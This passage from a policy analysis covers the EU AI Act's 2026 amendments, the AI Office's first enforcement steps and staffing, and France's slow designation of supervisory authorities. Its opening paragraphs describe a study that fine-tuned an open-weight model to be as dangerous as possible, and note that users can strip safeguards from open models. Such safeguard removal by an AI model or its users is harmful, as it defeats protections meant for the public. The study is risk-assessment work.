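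None of these results separates open models from closed ones. OpenAI tried to do so before it released its open model gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, as an attacker with the weights might. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, and in biology it was only slightly more capable than existing open models. OpenAI took this as support for the release.

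The argument is reasonable for a single model, but every developer can make it, and each release raises the baseline for the next comparison. Developers also cannot recall copies of an open model or restore safeguards that users have removed. The AI Commission's defence of open models was fair for the models it knew, but the RAND study can no longer support it for the models of late 2026. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues, using a current open model with its safeguards removed, would come closest to settling the matter, though researchers would have to repeat it as models improved.

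### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) gives as one reason that many member states were late in choosing their supervisory authorities. The European Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

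| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | Unchanged |
| Code of practice | The European Commission could approve it by a formal legal act | The European Commission publishes an assessment of its adequacy |
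| AI systems that run on the provider's own model | AI Office monitors them | AI Office alone supervises most of them, with powers to inspect and fine |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the package neither suspends nor defers the duties on models. The change to the code is modest. Providers can still rely on a code that the European Commission has found adequate. But the European Parliament and Council state in the preamble that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a company that signs one can still be in breach.

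At the end of 2026, the duties on models are in force but the main rules on risky uses are not, which is almost the reverse of what France wanted in 2023.

Enforcement began on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The European Commission did not name them. Euractiv asked companies whether they were among the recipients, and Mistral was one of five that had not replied, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

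The AI Office may struggle to use its powers fully. It had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare reports that the policy group Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Under the amendments, the office is to receive "adequate resources", but the EU's budget procedure will determine the amount.

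### France since 2025

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, backed a twelve-month freeze on the duties for high-risk uses at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. She said that the AI Act brought too many uncertainties and that Europe must not hold its companies back while the United States and China led the race, as Armangau and Genovese (2025) reported in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. The final delay was sixteen months for uses such as recruitment, four more than France had asked for, and twelve months for AI inside regulated products.

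This fits the French government's general wish for lighter rules but is harder to reconcile with the legal argument of 2023, which relied on rules for how AI is used. The start-up association France Digitale called the package generally beneficial to young European companies. The European consumer organisation BEUC saw the proposal as deregulation that would benefit almost only large technology companies.

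France has been slower to carry out the parts of the AI Act assigned to national governments. The law required each member state to designate its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. The French government published its plan five weeks late, on 9 September, and made it subject to a vote in Parliament. *EU AI Act Implementation* says France has still not designated its authorities and counts 17 of them in the plan. The CNIL would oversee 15 kinds of use, the consumer and competition directorate DGCCRF 14, and the broadcasting regulator Arcom 7.

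Under the scheme proposed by DGCCRF and DGE (2025), the CNIL would have the largest role, covering employment, education, policing and border control. The AI Commission had wanted to widen the CNIL's mandate so that it would weigh innovation as well as privacy. The financial supervisor ACPR would handle banks and insurers, and France's highest courts would oversee AI that judges use. Two technical bodies, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the digital expertise centre PEReN, would advise the rest. A recruitment company whose software also handles customer complaints might have to deal with two or three of these bodies. *L'entreprise 5.0*, a Senate report on AI in business (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), calls French regulation of AI "particularly complex".

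The AI Commission wanted workable standards for the AI Act's transparency duties. The main step came in 2025, when the European Commission published a template for the summary of training data, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reported. The French Senate went further on 8 April 2026, passing a bill under which courts would presume that AI providers had used cultural works, so authors would not have to prove it.

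The AI Commission also proposed a world AI organisation, but governments have not created one. The summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025 produced Current AI, a foundation that has money to give for AI in the public interest. Martin Tisné, one of the Commission's fifteen members, helped to create it. A few days before the summit, France set up INESIA, a national institute that evaluates AI models. Neither body has regulatory powers.

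None of the seventeen authorities will supervise foundation models, whatever Parliament decides about them, because the AI Act reserves that task for the European Commission. Since July 2026, the Commission has also had sole responsibility for supervising most products that a company builds on its own model. The Commission's AI Office is therefore the main supervisor of Mistral's chat assistant, while the CNIL would supervise a French company that builds a recruitment tool on a Mistral model.
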